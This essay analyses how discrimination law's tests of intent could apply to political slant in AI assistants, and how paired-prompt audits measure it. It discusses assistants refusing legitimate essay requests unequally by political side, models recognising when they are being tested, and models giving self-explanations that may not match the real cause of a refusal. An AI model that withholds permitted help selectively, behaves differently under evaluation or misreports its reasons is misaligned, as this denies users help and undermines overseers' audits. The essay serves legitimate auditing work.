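The burden of persuading the court stays with the applicant throughout. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Court added that a judge or jury that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination but does not have to. The employer may have lied to hide something else, such as incompetence or a private quarrel.

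A request that the assistant could properly fulfil corresponds to a qualified applicant. A critic would show that the assistant refused such a request for a conservative essay but wrote the liberal counterpart. The developer might reply that the conservative request scored above the toxicity filter's limit, which is easy to check. If the filter gave the conservative request a score of 0.6 and the liberal one 0.7, but only the conservative request failed, the score cannot be the explanation. A reason is also suspicious if it changes every time a critic disproves it, or if it appears in no document from before the complaint.

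An employer normally knows why it rejected an applicant, but a developer often does not know why its model refused a request and may offer a wrong guess. Many American courts ask whether an employer honestly believed the reason it gave, since a mistaken reason is not a pretext if the employer believed it. By the same logic, a disproved explanation is much weaker evidence against a developer who was guessing than against one who had the filter's records and misreported them.

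The procedure is the same whichever group the plaintiff belongs to. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required members of majority groups to produce additional evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. Investigators of political slant could sensibly likewise require the same evidence for a slant against conservatives as for one against liberals, whatever they assume about the politics of people who work in technology.

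### Circumstantial evidence

Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, had 64,000 residents, of whom 27 were Black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 low- and moderate-income homes there and expected the tenants to be racially mixed. The village refused to rezone the site, which was reserved for single-family houses. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had not proved a racial purpose, but it listed the kinds of evidence that could have proved one. The list is not exhaustive, and most of it applies easily to decisions about a model.

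| Kind of evidence | What the Court noted about the village | What might correspond in a dispute about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the homes | Refusal rates of 12% and 4% |
| Historical background | Single-family zoning since 1959, and a policy on apartments older than the proposal | Earlier slants in the company's models, and how it dealt with them |
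| Sequence of events | Nothing suspicious, though a sudden zoning change after the plans became known would have been | A stricter filter the week after a conservative campaign began using the assistant |
| Departures from normal procedure | The usual steps, with two extra hearings | New instructions for raters that skipped the usual review |
| Departures from the usual criteria | A fairly consistent policy on where apartments could go | A filter that went into use despite failing the accuracy target set for others |
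| Statements made at the time | Minutes almost entirely about zoning | Design documents, staff messages and drafts of the instructions |

Unequal impact is only a starting point for proving intent, except in extreme cases. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners and granted them to almost all of the 80 or so other applicants. No neutral explanation was plausible. A model that refused every conservative request and no liberal ones would be comparable. A model that refuses 12% of conservative requests and 4% of liberal ones is very different, because it fulfils 88% of the conservative requests and, if it receives equal numbers from each side, a quarter of its refusals go against liberals.

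To use a departure from normal procedure as evidence of intent, plaintiffs must show what the normal procedure was. In this case, nobody had asked the village's own planner for an opinion on the proposal. The Supreme Court thought this curious, but the plaintiffs had not shown what part the planner normally played, so the omission proved nothing. AI developers change their methods from one model to the next, and some may have no settled procedure for instructing raters, so a critic can hardly show that they departed from their normal practice.

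The Court also accepted that some residents who spoke against the project at public hearings might have opposed minorities, but it found this did not show that the village board did. Political donations or social media posts by a developer's staff are similarly weak evidence of why the few people who chose the filter did so, although they are some evidence of the atmosphere in which people made decisions.

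### Patterns of decisions

Sometimes a plaintiff claims that an employer discriminated as a regular practice, rather than in a particular decision. *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977) is the leading case. The federal government sued a trucking company that had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The Supreme Court accepted these figures, together with testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, as proof of intentional discrimination. Once a plaintiff proves such a practice, the court presumes that individual applicants were victims of it, and the employer has to show otherwise for each one.

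The obvious counterpart is a large paired-prompt audit supported by individual transcripts, but it is weaker evidence of intent. (Courts treat statistical significance, or whether a difference could be due to chance, as a separate question.) The trucking company's figures reflected many hiring decisions by people at different terminals over several years. When so many separate decisions go the same way, accident is hard to believe. A model's refusals are not separate in this sense, because ten thousand of them may all result from one choice of labels for one filter. Sending more prompts makes it more certain that the gap exists, but adds very little evidence of why it exists.

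The relevant decisions are the developer's. Suppose that over two years the developer chose the raters, the filter's threshold, the example conversations and the system prompt, had a realistic alternative each time, and always took the option that moved the model to the left. This would be much closer to *Teamsters*, but the choices would still have to be reasonably independent. If the developer selected them all for their score on the same benchmark, and that benchmark leaned left, one innocent cause could explain the whole series.

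### Mixed motives

People often act for more than one reason. *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977) concerned a teacher whose contract a school board did not renew. The board gave two reasons: the teacher had made obscene gestures to students and had telephoned a radio station about a new dress code for teachers. The call was protected speech. The Supreme Court held that the teacher first had to show that the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the call. On the same day, the Court stated the same rule for discrimination in *Arlington Heights*.

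The Court later applied the same-decision test to Title VII in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989; excerpted in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*). An employer who proved that it would have made the same decision anyway escaped liability. Congress changed this in 1991, and an employer is now liable under Title VII if a protected trait was a motivating factor. Proving that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the plaintiff can recover.

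Suppose a developer adopted a strict filter to reduce harassment, and an internal message added that the filter would usefully quieten the right. The message would show that quietening the right was a motivating factor. The developer would then have to show that it would have chosen the same filter anyway. This is easier for a developer than for a school board, because the developer can repeat the selection. If its written rule was to use the threshold that made the fewest errors on a test set of abusive posts, anyone with the filter and the test set can work out which threshold the rule selects. The defence is strong if that is the threshold in use, but if the rule selects a more lenient one, the developer has to explain why it used a stricter one.

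The test concerns the decision, which does not always explain the slant. A developer might put a political instruction in the system prompt that has no measurable effect, because training had already produced all of the slant. An honest finding would have to report that the instruction is good evidence of what the developer wanted, but not of what caused the 12% and 4% figures.

### Companies with many minds

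All these methods assume there is somebody whose reasons a court can examine. One objection is that a large company has no single reason for what it does. One team chooses the training text, another writes the instructions for raters, a contractor hires the raters, and an executive approves the result without reading most of it.

Courts have long dealt with this problem in legislatures, which, as the Supreme Court observed in *Arlington Heights*, rarely act for a single purpose or even for one that clearly dominates. The Court therefore asked whether discrimination was *a* motivating factor, not whether it was the main one. For companies, courts usually look at the people who made or influenced the decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made accusations against him, and a manager who did not share their hostility fired him partly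 because of those accusations. The Court held that the employer could be liable because the supervisors had intended such a result.

An executive who unknowingly approves politically motivated instructions for raters resembles the manager in *Staub*. The case is harder if a few contractors mark down conservative essays out of dislike, against their instructions. Those contractors intended the effect, and a court might hold the company responsible for what they did within their job, but this would not show that the developer wanted the slant. An investigation should separate whether a developer is responsible for an employee's motive from whether it shared that motive.

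### Models without intentions

Another objection is that a model may have no mind at all. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many laws make liability depend on intention, and that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability required intent in the program, companies could avoid liability by using a program in place of an employee. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the people who design, deploy and use these systems to objective standards instead. The law could require reasonable care, for instance, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

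This is a good argument for rules that do not depend on intent, such as the "reasonable efforts" clause, but it helps less in deciding whether a slant was intended. Feeney asked the Supreme Court to presume that everyone intends the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and the Court refused. Under that presumption, the developer who keeps left-leaning raters for their accuracy would be deemed to intend the resulting slant. That may be a reasonable way to allocate responsibility, but it removes the distinction between purpose and knowledge.

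The objection also means that investigators should look to statements by the people who built the assistant, rather than to the assistant's own explanations. An assistant asked why it declined to write an essay may reply that the essay would have been harmful to a vulnerable group. This can look like a statement by the decision-maker, the kind that courts value most. But it is another output of the system under investigation, and its wording may come from training examples unrelated to the actual cause of the refusal.

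### Intent hidden in data choices

A developer who wanted a slant would seldom need to write an instruction for it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe how choices about examples, labels and the outcome to predict can disadvantage a group by accident, much as by-product slant arises. A prejudiced decision-maker, they add, can make the same choices on purpose, and the result will look the same. The law already prohibits this practice, which they call masking, as disparate treatment, but it is difficult to detect and prove.

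A developer who wants a left-leaning assistant could train its quality filter on examples from publications it likes and describe them as well written. It could hire raters from places that vote heavily for one party and say it chose those places for their good universities. It would document a respectable reason for each choice, and those reasons might even be true.

Masking is most likely to show up in records of what the developer knew and which alternatives it considered. If a team measured the political effects of five candidate filters that performed equally well at their official task, then picked the one with the largest leftward effect, the measurements make an innocent explanation less plausible. Without them, the same choice could easily be luck. This gives developers a reason to avoid testing for political effects, since those who never test leave no such record. *Feeney* partly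 reduces the problem, because knowing about an effect is not enough to prove purpose. A developer who tests its filters, finds a lean and records a good reason for its choice has some protection. A rule that treated the test itself as proof of intent would discourage testing.

### Direct discrimination in Britain and the EU

British and European law give motive a smaller role. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a married couple, both aged 61, visited a council swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so the husband had to pay and the wife did not. The council only wanted to help people on low incomes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination, because the husband would have got in free but for his sex.

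The contrast with American law is easy to exaggerate, because good motives do not excuse an explicit distinction there either. The Supreme Court said in *Feeney* that an explicit racial classification is presumptively invalid whatever its supposed motive. For a model, the equivalent would be a guideline under which raters had to judge one named party's arguments more strictly. If politics were a protected trait, that guideline would be direct discrimination even if its writer sincerely believed that the party's supporters misused the assistant more often.

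British and EU law use a separate category for neutral criteria, indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An employer or service provider can justify a neutral rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The toxicity filter and the choice of raters for their accuracy would belong in this category.

The greater difference is in the burden of proof. Once a claimant in Britain or the EU establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the defendant has to prove that none occurred. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the defendant only has to offer a reason. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 case about the Danish employers' association, the EU's Court of Justice went further for pay systems that employees could not understand. If women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did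 not discriminate. This approach is attractive for language models because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. But shifting the burden of proof only determines who loses when the cause of a slant is unknown, without revealing the cause. A developer that cannot explain its model might lose under the *Danfoss* rule even though it never wanted a slant.

### Where the law protects political opinion

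Most of these rules would not apply directly to a dispute about political slant. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and no general federal statute protects political opinion in private employment or consumer services. However, the Supreme Court held in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) and later cases that the Constitution protects most public employees from being dismissed for their party affiliation, with an exception for jobs that reasonably require political loyalty. Some local laws go further. The District of Columbia prohibits discrimination based on political affiliation, and Seattle prohibits it based on political ideology.

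In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects religion and philosophical belief in services and employment. A political belief can qualify if it is serious, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society, but a passing opinion does not qualify, and support for a party may not. Northern Ireland has a separate law that explicitly protects political opinion. The EU's employment directive covers "religion or belief", which the Court of Justice has interpreted as excluding political belief.

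Even where the law protects political opinion, it protects people, whereas a paired-prompt audit compares requests. A model that refuses to write an essay against immigration would refuse a liberal student as well as a conservative one. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), after a bakery in Northern Ireland refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the bakers objected to the message and would have refused it to anyone. It was less sure about political opinion, since a customer's opinions are closely connected with the message they order, but held that the law should not force the bakers to express a view they deeply disagreed with. A developer accused of refusing conservative essays would rely on both points. Its critics would reply that the people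 who request such essays are mostly conservatives, and that an assistant open to everyone is not much like a small family bakery.

### Disparate impact since 2025

The US federal government is cutting back its enforcement of disparate-impact rules, which affects how far a critic can rely on effects alone. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing these rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains that the Supreme Court had already decided that Title VI does not allow private plaintiffs to sue over disparate impact.

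In April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* on a provision of the Voting Rights Act that explicitly refers to results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, the Court held that a state violates the provision only when the evidence supports a strong inference that it intentionally drew its districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* criticises the decision for turning a ban on discriminatory results, which Congress had deliberately extended in 1982, back into a ban on discriminatory purpose.

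The Office of Legal Counsel applied similar reasoning to Title VII in June 2026. It argued that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion test after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Among repairs to a slanted model, adjusting refusals until both sides' rates match resembles throwing out the results, while correcting labels that are demonstrably wrong resembles writing a better test before anyone takes it.

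To avoid the constitutional problem, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat disparate impact as a method of exposing hidden intent. An employer could defend any practice that rationally serves a valid purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that this practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative, no more costly or burdensome, would reduce it. Refusing an alternative that has no disadvantages suggests that the employer wanted the disparity. (The Supreme Court made a comparable demand of people challenging an electoral map in *Alexander v. South Carolina NAACP* in 2024.)

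This account of Title VII is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer, Duke Power, lost although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. That is a fair reading of the facts, but it does not match the Supreme Court's reasoning, which was that Congress had aimed the law at consequences and not simply at motives. The Office's opinion does not bind the courts. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that it leaves Title VII unchanged and that employees can still sue. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, that no court had considered the proposed interpretation when the firm wrote.

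The refused alternative is still useful for investigating intent, whether or not the Office of Legal Counsel is right about the statute. Critics could offer the developer in the running example a relabelled filter that blocks the same amount of abuse, costs no more to run and cuts the gap from eight percentage points to one. A developer who never wanted the gap would have every reason to accept the filter, so rejecting it without a credible explanation is evidence of purpose beyond the original refusal rates.

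## What can paired-prompt audits show?

A paired-prompt audit produces results like the refusal rates in the running example, 12% of conservative requests and 4% of liberal ones. An auditor sends a model two requests that differ only in political side, repeats this for many topics, and compares the answers. The method comes from research on discrimination in hiring and housing, where researchers also had to judge decisions from the outside.

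### Correspondence tests in hiring

In a correspondence test, researchers apply for real jobs with invented résumés and vary a detail that suggests the applicant's race or sex. British researchers were running such tests by 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth records to pick first names that were much more common among either white or Black babies, and dropped names that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which one at each level carried a Black-sounding name. The same résumé therefore went to some employers under a name like Emily Walsh and to others under a name like Lakisha Washington.

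Employers responded to 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and to 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name raised the response rate by the same amount as eight more years of experience. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 the Black applicants.

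Differences in qualifications cannot explain this result, because the researchers assigned the names at random. The result also comes close to showing disparate treatment in the legal sense. Employers who call Emily but not an equally qualified Lakisha because of her name have treated her differently because of race, and they are also the decision-makers whose reasons a court would examine. An audit of a model, by contrast, tests a product. The people whose purpose is in dispute made their decisions months earlier and never saw the requests.

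### Hiring tests on language models

Researchers have since run correspondence tests on models that screen job applicants. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, obtained the applications of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first gave the real applications to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and compared its scores by group. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than white applicants, but white applicants did better if the cut-off was one point lower. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the groups might have differed in experience.

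The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Eight models rated the versions from 1 to 5. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the instructions, removed the interview transcripts, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

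Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes a version of the study with 11 models and the same pattern. It suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they tried to remove bias in post-training, which would make the gap a by-product of an effort to prevent discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because changing the name on an application shows that the model reacts to names but not why.

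Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got different results with newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked several candidates, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference in the study, or larger. The two studies used different models and different applications, so it is unclear whether models have become fairer or the later study's materials provoked less bias.

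### How to design a political audit

A political audit replaces the name on the résumé with the political side of a request. A careful one has seven steps.

1. The auditor writes mirrored requests, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter immigration limits and one for an essay in favour of looser limits. The two should match in tone, in length and in how far they depart from current policy. They should also cover several kinds of work, since an assistant may be fair about essays and unfair about jokes. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company combined 150 topics with nine types of task to make 1,350 pairs.
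2. The auditor rewords every pair several times. Phan and colleagues cite work from 2024 by Paul Röttger and others, who found that models' answers to forced-choice quizzes like the Political Compass are highly sensitive to paraphrasing. A result that depends on one wording is a fact about that wording. Both sides must receive every rewording. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that new wording had reversed a racial gap, but the Black and white names in that part of the test had been attached to different applications. The effect almost vanished when they compared like with like.
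3. The auditor sends each request several times, in separate conversations. Models choose words partly at random, so an assistant may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Separate conversations also prevent the model from seeing both halves of a pair.
4. Graders assess the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They cannot avoid seeing which side an essay supports, but an auditor can black out the topic of a refusal, so that a grader decides whether "I can't help with that" counts as one without knowing what the user wanted.
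5. The auditor tests the graders for a lean of their own. One way is to give them pairs of essays that people from both parties have already judged equally good, and see whether they prefer one side.
6. The auditor includes pairs with a known answer. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data to find out how large a gap had to be before their method detected it reliably. A political auditor could instruct a test model to refuse every tenth conservative request and check that the audit notices.
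7. The auditor publishes the plan before collecting any data (preregistration), including which comparisons will count. Someone who tests 100 topics separately should expect about five to show a gap at the usual 5% threshold even if the model has no lean at all.

Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models ranked them equal every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test. An obvious audit may therefore reveal little about ordinary use. The results do not show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked the candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby. A political auditor can reduce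 the problem by writing requests as real users do, with some context and the occasional typo.

### Who should grade the answers?

Most large audits use a language model to grade answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score its own and competitors' models. As a check, it had other models grade some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgements about even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

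Consistency between graders is useful, but two graders trained on similar text could share a lean and agree about everything. Their disagreements are more informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one answer politely discussed the request without fulfilling it. GPT-5 sometimes rated such pairs even-handed, but Claude did not. In the running example, the assistant sometimes declines and offers a balanced overview, and a lenient grader would miss some of those refusals.

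The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not use their own models to judge what counts as biased. Hall's research found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Hall also doubts that the public would trust a company that grades its own models. That concern is persuasive even if the grading is accurate. Anthropic has partly addressed it by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with another grader.

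### What published audits have found

OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 used five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative, so it is not strictly paired. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Strongly worded questions produced more, and liberal ones more than conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics, so this figure is very weak evidence of how it handles political requests.

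A month later, Anthropic reported how often models gave both halves of a pair comparable help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without. A more serious limitation for studying slant is that the score doesn't show which side got more help. A model could score 66% whether its unequal responses all favored conservatives or all favored liberals. The published refusal rates, such as 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4, also combine both sides.

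Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had people judge the direction of models' slant. The researchers first asked 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then compared anonymised answers and made 180,126 judgements of their slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Because Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the direction, partisan suspicion is unlikely to explain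 the whole result.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *The Washington Post* put questions from the same study to six newer models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper also asked each question five times and had a language model sort those answers, and the model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. Five of the six models gave one-sided answers far more often than Gemini did, and most of those answers leaned left. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably pushed some models into choosing a side, but it cannot fully explain the results, because Gemini presented both sides in 93%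 of its answers under the same limit.

Phan and colleagues returned to paired prompts in May 2026, with 50 pairs of topics such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They asked models to argue for and against each topic, and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers in two ways. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, judged against a list of 38 manipulation techniques. Helpfulness Consistency averages the helpfulness of the individual answers. Despite its name, it does not compare the two sides, so a model that helped only liberals could score the same as one that gave everyone partial help. The researchers also tested current models on Anthropic's public set of prompt pairs.

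Four models appear in both this work and the newspaper's test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the individual percentages from the newspaper's test, which are in the first column of figures below. The other three columns are from Phan and colleagues.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
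|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers of the four models, yet scored almost the same as Gemini on even-handedness. These results are compatible because a model can take the liberal side when a user asks what should happen to the electoral college and still write a good essay for either side on request. An auditor therefore has to specify which behaviour the audit tests. The running example is about help with essays, so a quiz about the assistant's opinions would be poor evidence of whether that help is slanted.

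Even-handedness scores for one model can also vary widely. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues ran the same pairs. The new version may be less balanced, but a change in the system prompt or the grading could also have lowered the score.

### How easily developers can reduce the differences

Phan and colleagues also trained a model to treat the two sides alike. They took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and rewarded it for answers that were helpful and whose framing fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They combined the two rewards because a model trained only for balance would learn to hedge everything, while one trained only for helpfulness would adopt whatever stance the user wanted. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and even-handedness on Anthropic's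 pairs rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers used different judge models for training and testing, so the improvement does not just reflect training to one judge's preferences.

The experiment makes it harder for a developer accused of refusing a cheap fix to claim that none exists. It does not show how much the fix would cost in a much larger commercial model, or what else it might change. Instructions alone may not be enough. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

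### Could the gap be due to chance?

Suppose an auditor tests the assistant in the running example on 400 new pairs. In 48 pairs it refuses only the conservative request, in 24 it refuses only the liberal one, and in the other 328 it writes both essays. It therefore refuses 12% of the conservative requests and 6% of the liberal ones, a somewhat smaller gap than in the original figures.

Only the 72 discordant pairs, in which the assistant treated the two requests differently, are informative about a lean. If political side made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The auditor would expect 36 refusals on each side. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays from the expected number, is half the square root of the number of tosses: √72 ÷ 2 = √18, or about 4.24. The distance between the actual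 and expected counts, in standard deviations, is

z = (48 − 36) / √18 ≈ 2.83.

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance in about one audit in 200. A shortcut for any such audit is to subtract the smaller discordant count from the larger and divide by the square root of their sum. For the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, this gives (111 − 46) / √157, or about 5.2.

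American courts use the same measure. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Texas county where 79% of residents were Mexican American had summoned 870 people for grand jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but only 339 were summoned, about 29 standard deviations fewer. The Supreme Court commented that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a suspect explanation, and repeated this a few months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about the hiring of Black teachers. The audit's z of 2.83 is above two but below three. If the liberal refusals had stayed at 4%, or 16 pairs, z would have been exactly 4.

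The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but in practice they often are not. Suppose the auditor made the 400 pairs by wording each of 100 topics in four ways, and the assistant always treated the four versions of a topic alike. The audit would then contain only 18 independent discordant results, 12 against conservative requests and 6 against liberal ones. z would fall to 6 / √18, or about 1.41, and an imbalance of that size could easily be due to chance. New topics therefore add more information than new wordings of old ones, and repeated samples of the same wording add the least.

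### Is the gap large enough to matter?

With enough pairs, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a model refused only the conservative request in 2,100 of 40,000 pairs and only the liberal request in 1,900, z would be about 3.2, although the refusal rates would differ by half a percentage point.

For this reason employment law also has a rough test of how large a disparity is. Under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Gaebler and colleagues call this ratio the adverse impact ratio. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment it was 6.45 / 9.65, or 67%, well below the threshold.

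The assistant in the new audit wrote 88% of the conservative essays and 94% of the liberal ones. The conservative rate is 94% of the liberal rate, so the assistant passes comfortably, although its gap of six percentage points is almost twice as wide as the employers' gap. The rule is lenient when most applicants succeed. An assistant that wrote every liberal essay could refuse one conservative request in five and still pass. The same results look worse if the auditor compares refusals, because the conservative refusal rate of 12% is double the liberal rate of 6%. Both comparisons are accurate, but an honest report would give the rates for both groups so that readers do not have to rely on a ratio chosen for its effect.

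### The same counts from four causes

A z of 2.83 makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap between 48 and 24 refusals, but it does not help to choose between the four causes in the running example. A filter trained on skewed labels, the balance of web text and planted text could each produce exactly these counts. So could a deliberate instruction, if it covered only certain conservative political causes and enough of the 400 pairs involved them. To find out when the gap appeared, someone would have to compare the base model with the finished one.

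Audits have found outputs that contradict the developer's stated aim. The social media company Gab says it built its chatbot Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". In the test Schaul describes, Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. Someone who inferred Gab's intent from these answers would have concluded that the company wanted a liberal chatbot. Arya's slant more likely came from an underlying model or from training text, and whatever Gab did was not enough to reverse it.

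Grok is a more ambiguous case. It gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones, but on transgender rights it took only the right-leaning position, which matches the publicly stated view of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. An exception that matches an owner's opinion suggests intervention more strongly than a general lean does, because many models share that lean. Still, this is one topic out of about 30, and anyone who checks that many answers against a famous person's opinions has a good chance of finding a match.

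### Are mirrored requests really alike?

Correspondence tests treat discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this model is wrong because race consists of social meanings and practices that affect how people understand everything else about a person. For example, an employer may read a gap in employment differently under the name Jamal than under the name Greg, so swapping the names can also change how the employer interprets the rest of the résumé.

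Kohler-Hausmann also describes discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", one that, like "cruel", both describes an action and judges it. Calling a difference discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the categories mean and a theory of what is fair, and an experiment alone cannot provide either.

The objection is more damaging to political audits. Changing an applicant's name leaves their degrees and experience the same, but replacing "stricter" with "looser" in a request about immigration changes the claim that the essay has to defend. The two positions rest on different evidence and threaten different people. OpenAI's published example questions have this problem. The strongly liberal question about the border uses the word "racist" and says that children are dying there. The strongly conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks why the military is not protecting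 it. Each side might recognise its own rhetoric, but one question alleges racism and the other proposes a policy, so an assistant may handle them differently for reasons other than politics. The same difficulty affects OpenAI's finding that charged liberal questions have a greater effect than charged conservative ones.

Unequal requests also undermine the calculation of z, which was based on the assumption that a model without a lean would split the 72 discordant pairs evenly. Suppose the conservative requests in the audit happened to be harsher, and a filter that responded only to harshness would send 60% of the discordant pairs against them. The expected number would be about 43 instead of 36, and z would fall from 2.83 to 1.15. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Hazelwood*. The school district had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405. If the comparison group was all teachers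 in the St. Louis area, 15.4% of whom were Black, the expected number was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If the city of St. Louis was excluded, the Black share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which comparison was right.

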